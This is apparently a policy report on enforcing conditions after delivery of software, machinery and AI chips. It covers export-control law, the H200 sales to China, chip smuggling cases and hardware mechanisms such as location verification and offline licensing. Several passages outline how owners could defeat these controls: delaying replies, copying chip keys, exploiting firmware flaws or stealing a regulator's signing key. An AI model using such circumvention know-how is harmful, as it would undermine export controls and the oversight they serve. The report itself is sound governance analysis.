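The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law for US states to adopt, tried to limit self-help by licensors. In its original form, the user had to agree to the self-help term, the licensor had to give 15 days' notice, and a court could review the decision, according to Wiggin and Dana's *E-Commerce UCITA The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. The act also banned some uses of self-help whatever the contract said, including those likely to endanger public health or safety.

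The Society for Computers and Law's *UCITA* sets out supporters' argument that a licensor facing substantial harm from a breach needed a quick way to protect its vital rights. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, countered that 15 days' notice might be too short. The notice would have to reach the right lawyer, who would have to learn about the dispute, hire local counsel and get a hearing and a ruling before the software stopped.

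Another objection was security, and it applies equally to an off-switch in an AI chip. The computer scientists Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford warned state lawmakers that if a vendor could shut a system down remotely, someone else might be able to too, according to Linux Today's *The Fine Print in UCITA*. UCITA's drafters prohibited electronic self-help altogether in 2002. By then the model law had largely failed, and only Virginia and Maryland ever adopted it.

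Licensors could still restrict software in advance. Cohen (1998), in *Copyright and the Jurisprudence of Self-Help*, examined an earlier draft of the law that allowed both self-help after a breach and "regulation of performance", in which the program blocks unauthorised use. The simplest example is a copy that stops working on an agreed date. A licensor that relies on expiring keys can decline to issue the next one without breaking into anyone's computer, although the user may still sue, as Nayara did over SAP's keys.

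### Machines that depend on software

Copying is less of a problem when the software runs a physical machine, because the user cannot duplicate the machine. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it was taken more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya, where a remote lock prevented the thieves from using it. A Ukrainian contact told the reporters who broke the story that the thieves were looking for someone to bypass the lock, and could make money from the spare parts even if they failed.

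Such locks can be broken. American farmers had been using modified software from Ukraine for years to get around Deere's repair restrictions. In August 2022 a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed how someone with physical access could take over the computer behind a Deere tractor's display.

Some locks work without a network connection. Some precision machine tools contain a sensor that disables them when anyone moves them, and the owner has to ask the manufacturer to unlock them. This lets the manufacturer enforce a condition on retransfer without sending inspectors, as long as the new owner cannot defeat the sensor.

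The most valuable machines with a reported off-switch belong to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, which print the finest circuits on chips and cost roughly $200 million or more each. In May 2024, press reports based on anonymous sources said that ASML and TSMC could disable them remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Both companies declined to comment, and there is no public evidence of how well the switch would work. Even without the switch, an invader would struggle to keep the machines running, because they need frequent maintenance, spare parts and updates from ASML.

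### How customers respond

Locking a stolen tractor does the supplier little harm, since honest customers are glad that thieves cannot use it. TSMC likewise has its own reasons to want a switch that would stop an invader. Cutting off a paying customer does more harm, because others in a similar position start to wonder whether they will be next. Nayara, which owns about 8% of India's refining capacity according to S&P Global, called Microsoft's suspension of its services a "dangerous precedent". In the SAP case, Nayara argued that such cut-offs leave Indian companies at the mercy of foreign interpretations of the law, according to Rediff's *Nayara vs SAP*.

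Customers outside a dispute may also leave. In May 2025 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but that October the court confirmed it would replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

The harder a product is to replace, the longer a supplier keeps the leverage that comes from being able to cut off access. Nayara found temporary email within days. US restrictions cut the Chinese company Huawei off from its foreign business-management system in 2019, and it announced its own replacement in 2023. In March 2022 Vladimir Putin ordered Russian state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure by 2025, but many organisations missed the deadline. Chip-design tools are even harder to replace,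 but the 2025 cut-off gave Chinese companies another reason to fund and buy domestic ones.

These withdrawals also weaken the link between complying with a licence and keeping access. Nayara lost service because of who owned it, and the Chinese chip designers because of a trade dispute between governments. Complying with their licences could not have prevented either cut-off. If recipients expect to lose access whatever they do, the threat of withdrawal gives them little reason to keep their promises.

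## What can a government enforce once AI chips are abroad?

A government enforcing conditions on AI chips has a limited number of objects to track, because chips cannot be copied the way software can. US law covers the chips wherever they go, but officials struggle to find out what happens to them and may have little left to withhold from a holder under another government's laws.

### How US law follows a chip

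A controlled chip stays subject to the US Export Administration Regulations after it leaves the United States. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or its use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either may need a US licence, even if nobody involved is American. The regulations also cover certain goods made abroad with American technology, including the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

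After an illegal export, a provision called General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone who knows about the violation from using, selling, storing or servicing the item. In theory, an illegal shipment could make a data centre unusable, because even repairing the chips would break US law.

In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on Chinese-headquartered companies that let data centres keep using unlicensed chips, but only "until further notice", according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that this relief covers only "bona fide operators", a term BIS does not define. BIS can therefore still threaten to make the chips unusable, although nobody knows whether it would.

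The guidance was stricter about new shipments. An exporter that supplies a Chinese-headquartered company without a licence is liable even if it did not know who owned the customer.

### Penalties for a foreign holder

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and courts can imprison people for up to 20 years. But a foreign company with no staff or property in the United States can ignore the fine unless it wants to keep trading with Americans. BIS can make such trade very difficult by adding the company to its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell it American technology, and BIS usually denies it.

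The Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how much damage a cut-off can do. In 2017 it admitted illegally supplying Iran with American equipment and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. In 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE, which depended on American chips, announced within a month that it had stopped its main operations. To get the ban lifted, it paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the US government.

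The ban lasted only three months. After an appeal from Xi Jinping, President Trump intervened, saying that too many Chinese jobs were at risk. The United States had enormous leverage over ZTE, but its willingness to use it depended on its wider relations with China.

BIS has also used the threat of blacklisting to get inspectors into foreign companies. In October 2022 it announced that it would put a company on a warning list if the company's government blocked an inspection for 60 days, and that it could move the company to the Entity List after 60 more days. China's Commerce Ministry, which had been delaying visits, began to allow them, and by December BIS had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS blacklisted nine Russian companies. The threat had little force there because Washington had already cut Russia off from most advanced technology after the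 invasion of Ukraine.

### The H200 sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the terms for selling H200s to China. The main ones, besides the laboratory test, are:

- **Volume.** The total computing power of the H200s exported to China may not exceed half that of the H200s shipped to American customers since the product's launch.
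- **Customers.** The Chinese buyer's screening must keep out military users and blacklisted companies. The exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Trained models.** A buyer that rents out its chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
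- **Resale.** A buyer that wants to pass the chips to another Chinese company needs a new licence, which BIS will presumably refuse.

The volume cap is the easiest term to enforce because it binds the exporter, and BIS can check it against sales records before granting each licence. The cap rises as American customers buy more H200s, but it may now be nearly fixed because those customers are moving to newer chips.

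For the other terms, the American exporter collects the buyer's promises and certifies them to BIS, so the exporter is the easiest party to punish if the promises were false from the start. But if the buyer breaks them later, the exporter may have done nothing wrong.

The condition on trained models would be particularly hard to enforce. Chinese developers often publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would bar a cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s. BIS would easily notice if the company did so, but would struggle to prove which chips it had used.

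In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) doubt that the United States can audit or enforce these terms inside China. A buyer could redirect chips after import or use a shell company to hide the real user. China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces also makes it hard to tell which uses are military.

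There have been few deliveries to test these doubts on. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the rule would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had since received about 10,000 each. Those two deliveries are about 2% of the estimated maximum.

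More chips may have left the United States without reaching the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) gave an estimate that 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. That number looks high compared with the other reports, since the chips would be worth $15 billion at $25,000 each. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips stored there already count as delivered.

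Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping powerful AI chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Much of the delay came from Beijing. Tang and Tran relay reports that Chinese regulators approved imports selectively, told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and sometimes required them to buy Chinese chips as well, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Tang and Tran expect China to use the H200 temporarily while its own industry grows. Beijing also sees detailed disclosure of customers as a counterintelligence concern, which gives it another reason to buy Chinese chips.

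The main American penalty for a Chinese buyer that broke its promises would be to refuse to sell it more H200s, but this threat is weaker because the buyer's own government is already limiting how many it can have. The United States could make a stronger threat by offering better chips that it could later withhold, but it would have to be willing to sell them.

The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, would let Congress review and block chip exports to China much as it can block arms sales. The bill would strengthen control before delivery but would not make it easier to enforce promises afterwards.

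### Which conditions survived in the UAE?

The Emirati company G42 made its biggest concessions before it received large numbers of American chips. In 2023 and 2024, under US pressure over its links with China, it began removing Huawei equipment from its systems and sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42. American officials could see whether G42 had taken these steps, and reversing them would be expensive.

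Later conditions applied to conduct after delivery. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (quoted in Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). Eight months later, Washington dropped the licence requirement. Freifeld reported that the change also covered G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, and American companies operating in the United Arab Emirates, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI.

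This change may have ended the earlier conditions even for chips already in the UAE. Under section 750.7 of the export regulations, a foreign recipient is normally no longer bound by a licence's conditions once the same item can be exported without a licence. The security and reporting duties could continue under the July change or the 2025 agreement between the two governments. But if they continue only under a diplomatic agreement, Washington cannot treat a violation as a breach of a licence.

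General US export rules still apply once the chips are abroad. G42 cannot send them to China without US permission or knowingly let a Chinese military company use them. The US can also remove a company from the approved list, but officials would first have to notice a problem, and they have lost a regular occasion to ask questions because G42 no longer has to apply for licences.

### Chinese customers in foreign data centres

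Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them legally in a country such as Malaysia. The chips stayed with their owner and did not leave the country. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power in this way was not subject to its rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

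The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route by regulating what the chips are for. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that senders now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies wherever in the world the chips are going.

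The rule also covers later changes in use. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100 chips to serve local banks and in 2027 decides to rent half of them to a Chinese developer. The new use requires a US licence even though the chips stay in the same racks. The company needs that licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 758 H100s, or about 333 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each.

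A developer could still do serious work below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At the same efficiency, training on 758 H800s would have taken about five months. Today's leading models need far more computing power, so the rule would do much more to slow a company trying to match them.

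Developers could also rent chips from several places at once. The rule partly covers this by adding up the chips in "linked" data centres that work as a single system, but it may not cover a developer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies. Tang and Tran report that some experts thought a threshold would have to be ten times lower to catch work split across ten clusters. A lower threshold would require cloud companies to collect more information about ordinary customers, including university researchers and start-ups.

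The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses a new official term for AI, says the rule aims to bring controls on remote access closer to those on shipments. It also formally scrapped the January 2025 controls on model weights. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

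### The 90-day demand

Many data centres were already serving Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Those that provide more than the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is relying on follow-on supply, since operators that use their old chips to serve these customers without a licence may not get new ones.

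Threatening to cut off future chip sales works better on an operator that plans to expand. Suppose an operator rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese developer for $2 an hour each, or about $88 million a year. If other customers would pay $1.60, dropping the developer would cost the operator about $18 million a year. An operator that hopes to fill two more buildings with Nvidia's newest chips would lose far more if it were cut off, so it will probably drop the developer. An operator that has finished building may keep the developer as a customer until its machines need replacing.

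The threat may also fail if an operator expects to lose access anyway. The rule requires a licence for Brazil and four South-East Asian countries regardless of who the operator's customers are, although it excludes buyers with US headquarters. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's view that these countries pose a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to the four Asian countries, so an honest operator there might doubt that it would gain anything by giving up a Chinese customer. BIS can restore the incentive by granting licences quickly to operators that comply.

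BIS also makes claims about the legality of past deployments, which Morrison Foerster describes as "significant but contestable". If a past shipment lacked a required licence, General Prohibition Ten might make it illegal to keep using or repairing the chips. That would give BIS leverage even over operators that don't want new chips.

But the operators have a strong reply, because BIS said for years that remote computing was outside its rules, with some exceptions. In May 2025 it warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew their chips would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese shopping company could still reasonably think it was acting legally. In the operator's view, the United States is now adding a condition after delivery, much as it did when it demanded wider inspections in India in return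 for fuel for Tarapur.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, could settle the question of authority in future cases by extending export controls to cloud computing services. BIS would then no longer have to base its case on the export or transfer of a chip, but it would still need a way to make a foreign cloud company obey.

### Finding a breach

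Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the number for 2024 was between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. At the time, BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one of them covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. The officers were responsible for every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

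Prosecutors have brought some large cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the American server maker Super Micro over sales to a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Prosecutors allege that the group sent many of these servers on to China and set up dummy servers to deceive auditors. If so, inspectors can be misled even when they count machines, which is much easier than checking how the machines are used.

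These cases may deter other smugglers, particularly those who live in or travel to countries that cooperate with the United States. But they usually come a year or more after the shipments, and a U.S. conviction does not recover servers that are already in China.

Host governments can act where American officials have no police powers. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or move them through the country. Both governments want American technology and investment, which gives them reason to help, but they also earn money from data centres with Chinese customers.

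The Megaspeed case shows how hard it can be to establish what happened to exported chips, even when investigators know which company to examine. Megaspeed, a cloud company, bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in South-East Asia. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade the rules. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no evidence of diversion. A year later, reports still differed on the scale of the business. CyberScoop put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and said some of the chips may have gone to China. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carried a headline about more than $7 billion of sales to China.

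CyberScoop calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while other reports call it Singaporean. The difference matters because the need for a licence depends on where a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS has never settled whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent.

Tang and Tran point out that remote use leaves better records than smuggling because cloud companies measure each customer's use for billing. But the operator keeps those records, and it may be the party breaking the rules. A Chinese developer can also conceal its identity by using an intermediary. An inspector who visits the data center will see the same chips running whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese weapons laboratory. Some members of Congress support the proposed Chip Security Act, which would require chips to report their location, but this would not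 identify the customer either.

### How long do the chips stay useful?

Company accounts give a rough idea of how long AI chips last. In 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over up to six years, Meta used five and a half, and Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five because AI was advancing quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic and that the companies were overstating their profits. Accounting choices affect profits, so neither side's figure is a direct measurement of how long the chips last.

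Physical failure is probably not the main limit on how long the chips stay useful. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have such a fault each year, and technicians can fix many of these faults. An operator with that many chips could lose a few every week and still have most of its computing power after five years.

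Refusing software updates would also take years to hurt a recipient. Nvidia supported the V100, a chip from 2017, in new versions of its programming software until 2025, and the older versions still work. A skilled recipient could write some of the missing software itself.

Most operators retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A recipient that cannot buy newer chips has less reason to retire its old ones. American data centres are already retiring H200s, according to Tang and Tran, while the same chip is better than almost anything a Chinese company can buy at home. The buyers Washington trusts least may therefore keep their chips the longest. An H200 that reached China in August 2026 could still be in use in 2032, long after its buyer stopped wanting more of them.

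## Can AI chips enforce conditions themselves?

A chip could help enforce a condition by reporting where it is or what it is running, or by stopping when a permit runs out. Engineers call such features hardware-enabled mechanisms. In the model, reporting raises p, the chance that the supplier detects a breach, and the ability to stop raises r, the share of delivered value the supplier can disable. Neither feature changes q, the chance that the supplier acts.

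### Location verification

To check where a chip is, a trusted server in a known place sends it a random number and times the round trip. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and returns the signed number. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number shows that the answer is new.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre, cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

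An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than light allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can appear farther from Singapore than it is, but not nearer. Having a computer in Singapore answer for the chip does not help, because that computer would have to forward the number to Shenzhen to be signed. The method fails if someone copies the key off the chip, because a computer in Singapore could then sign the number itself.

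*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that a slow reply doesn't show that a chip is outside an approved region, because the host can add delay. A workable rule would therefore require owners to show that their chips are close to an approved server, rather than require officials to prove that a chip is in China, which they could almost never do.

Measuring internet delays from several servers can narrow down a chip's location. These delays match distance only loosely, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing them with past measurements from each server and choosing the most likely area. In the test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates*, 167 servers placed a V100 within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. They located a newer B200 to within 44 km, partly because the network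 of servers nearby was denser. The test identified each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware, which gives weaker guarantees than a built-in key, so it suits cooperative hosts.

Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart. A location check also cannot show who is using the chip.

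Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the method as highly effective and much less intrusive than an inspection. They would run it continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. The method would also make the scheme alleged in the Super Micro case harder to repeat, because a dummy server with a copied serial number cannot sign anything. However, a chip can't respond while it is in a shipping crate, so if smugglers diverted it on the way, the supplier would find out only when it missed its first report.

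Nvidia already offers a version of this, a monitoring tool now called Fleet Intelligence. It announced the tool in December 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that using it was optional. The tool estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the tool covered more than 100,000 deployed chips. For comparison, 100,000 chips is a fifth of what the United Arab Emirates alone could reportedly buy in a year under its 2025 deal.

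Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Its strongest leverage is the supply of new chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, said his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get export approval.

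If the owner cuts the connection, the chip keeps working and the supplier learns only that it has stopped reporting. An honest operator's chip may also stop reporting because of an outage or because the operator keeps sensitive work on an isolated network. The supplier has to decide how long a chip may go without reporting and be willing to punish a customer without proof that the chip has moved. Better detection alone also doesn't give the supplier leverage after the last delivery.

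### Offline licensing

Offline licensing is designed to preserve leverage after delivery, because the recipient still needs new licenses from the supplier or a regulator. It works much like expiring software keys, except that the chip itself checks the license.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, set out a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips by updating their firmware. A licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs it with a private key. The process then runs as follows:

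1. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used before.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and begins work.
4. It subtracts each clock cycle from the allowance. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

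Petrie's sample licence allows a million billion cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip, that would last about a week. Other versions would slow the chip down when the allowance ran out, which would do less damage if the regulator had made a mistake.

Chips can receive licences without an internet connection. The owner can email a list of its chips to the regulator and carry the licences into an isolated data centre by hand. An owner cannot escape the licensing by disconnecting its chips, because they stop when their last licence runs out. However, an owner that has saved up six months of licences can run its chips for another six months. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

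The design needs three security features: the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, block a return to older versions, and have some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. But the protected memory might have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. If a chip has to last five years and can record 100 licences, each licence must cover at least 18 days. Restarting a chip wastes the rest of its current licence, so in practice licences would have to be longer, and a regulator's cut-off would take longer to work.

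Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for licensing firmware would take about three months and a more robust version about six months. He compared the work with the limits that Nvidia put on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which he thought were probably harder to build. But within weeks of introducing those limits, Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted the limit on one of its graphics cards. Petrie notes that a single flawed release of licensing firmware could similarly unlock every chip not yet running a later version.

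Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a stronger design that needs new chips. Thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip would each require a separate licence and control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Each security circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. He had earlier estimated that hardware-based licensing would take two to four years to arrive.

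Both of Petrie's designs stop a chip unless permission arrives, because a supplier has no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that somebody has hidden and disconnected. But honest users' chips also stop if the licensing service breaks down. To reduce this risk, Petrie would make licences last for days and keep backup routes for delivering them, such as satellite links or couriers.

Licensing would add much more to leverage than location checks. In the worked example, if the supplier could remove all the value of the delivered chips instead of half, leverage after the fifth and last tranche would be 75, above the 60 that the recipient gains from a breach. As the chips aged, leverage would fall below 60 after about seven months, or after about 22 months if location checks also raised the chance of detection to 0.9. Licensing would also give the supplier back some control, because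 a chip without a licence can't do any more work for a banned user.

### Remote attestation

With remote attestation, a chip reports the state of its own software. As it starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded. When someone requests a report, the chip signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old report. The requester checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the fingerprint against a list of approved versions.

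Fleet Intelligence, which is already on the market, uses Nvidia's attestation service to verify that chips are running approved firmware, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. Nvidia has also published the code of the program that collects the data, so customers can see what it sends. But Voltgrid News cites a report that this attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That would exclude the H100s and H200s now in many foreign data centres, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites earlier researchers' view that the H100's security hardware could support location reports.

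A supplier enforcing a condition would like to know what work the chip is doing, which is harder to find out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes chips that sign certificates confirming how they produced a result, such as a trained model. An operator could then show a regulator that it had kept a promise without handing over its data or model weights. But it could also leave out the certificates for forbidden work. The paper outlines how the chip's start-up checks might be able to prevent this.

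*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that more research is needed before AI chips can attest to their workloads, which means producing verifiable reports of what they are running. One obstacle is that a leading model trains on hundreds or thousands of chips at once, while the protected mode these reports rely on was first built for single chips. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin systems would extend that mode to a rack of 72 chips. Even a perfect report would cover only the computing and include no information about the customer.

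An outside sensor might do some of this job on older chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current a chip drew over 23.4 hours while it idled, trained a model or answered requests. Kimpson fitted a detector to the two permitted states, idling and answering requests, and tried to hide training from it in five ways. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time segments that contained training.

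The result is impressive, but it depends on the operator being honest at the start. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording normal work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Somebody also has to install the sensors and make sure they stay in place. The test distinguished training from other work, so it would not catch an operator that broke a promise not to serve a particular customer.

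An owner can disconnect its chips and stop sending reports without losing any computing power. Attestation alone therefore only helps with detection, as location checks do. It becomes more powerful if the regulator refuses to issue a new licence until it has received a satisfactory report. Baker and colleagues also discuss chips that would block forbidden work, but warn that making such chips tamper-proof faces major technical challenges.

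### How much would tampering cost?

All of these features depend on the owner being unable to alter the chip. The owner has the chip in its building, possibly for years, so a determined owner will eventually learn something about how to defeat the features. The supplier can still make tampering expensive and risky.

The cost of unlocking each chip matters more than whether anyone can unlock a single one. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a method that needs a specialist and expensive equipment for each chip may not be worth using. Petrie designed the newer off-switch mainly to resist a secret project with about $1 billion to spend that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Spending the whole budget on 10,000 chips would come to $100,000 each, about four times the price of an H200. If the same money unlocked 100,000 chips, the cost would be only $10,000 each, a low price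 for a buyer who cannot get chips legally. The most dangerous methods are therefore those that, once developed, can unlock many chips at little extra cost, such as exploiting a firmware flaw or using a key stolen from a regulator.

Detecting tampering helps against owners who have something to lose. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the supplier or an auditor demand the return of randomly chosen chips at short notice, to check that the owner still has them. An auditor could also examine the chips for damage. A cloud company that wants more chips next year would take a serious risk by tampering. But a government that had decided to seize a data centre would do it openly, so the supplier would learn nothing new from an inspection. Petrie treats a state working openly on chips in its possession as a harder case, partly because the state may know of unpublished weaknesses.

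### The dispute over kill switches

Supporters argue that chips with these features would let the United States export more. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says that without location checks BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept that many chips will be diverted. Petrie similarly argues that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers that export rules now exclude.

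The argument is convincing for a country such as Malaysia, where US officials mainly worry that chips will be shipped onward or used by somebody else. It is weaker for sales to China, where US officials know roughly where the chips are and worry about how the buyer will use them. It also depends on BIS approving more sales in return, which Nvidia cannot promise its customers.

Nvidia has rejected off-switches, writing in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). When it launched its location service that December, it repeated that there was no kill switch (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, 2025).

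The designs that researchers have proposed are public, unlike the secret backdoors that were part of Nvidia's argument, but they are still dangerous. A thief with the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie's remedies include secure backups, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must approve each licence. These would reduce the risk but add more institutions that could make a mistake or fall out with each other. The objection is much weaker against location checks, because a thief who learned how to time a chip's replies could not switch the chip off.

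China has objected to features that would let the United States track or stop chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied there were any. Chinese officials also warned the company against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. Their suspicion is understandable, because American lawmakers were proposing such features at the time. That suspicion also limits what the features can achieve, because Beijing may keep out chips that have them.

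In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the story.

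Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account is not neutral, but Nvidia's conduct supports it. After launching the location service, the company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Less than a year later, Nvidia was presenting the same tool as a way to combat smuggling and requiring some customers to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The change came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to testify to Congress about chips reaching China. Some form of location check is clearly feasible, but no public test has measured how well Nvidia's works against an owner who is trying to fool it.

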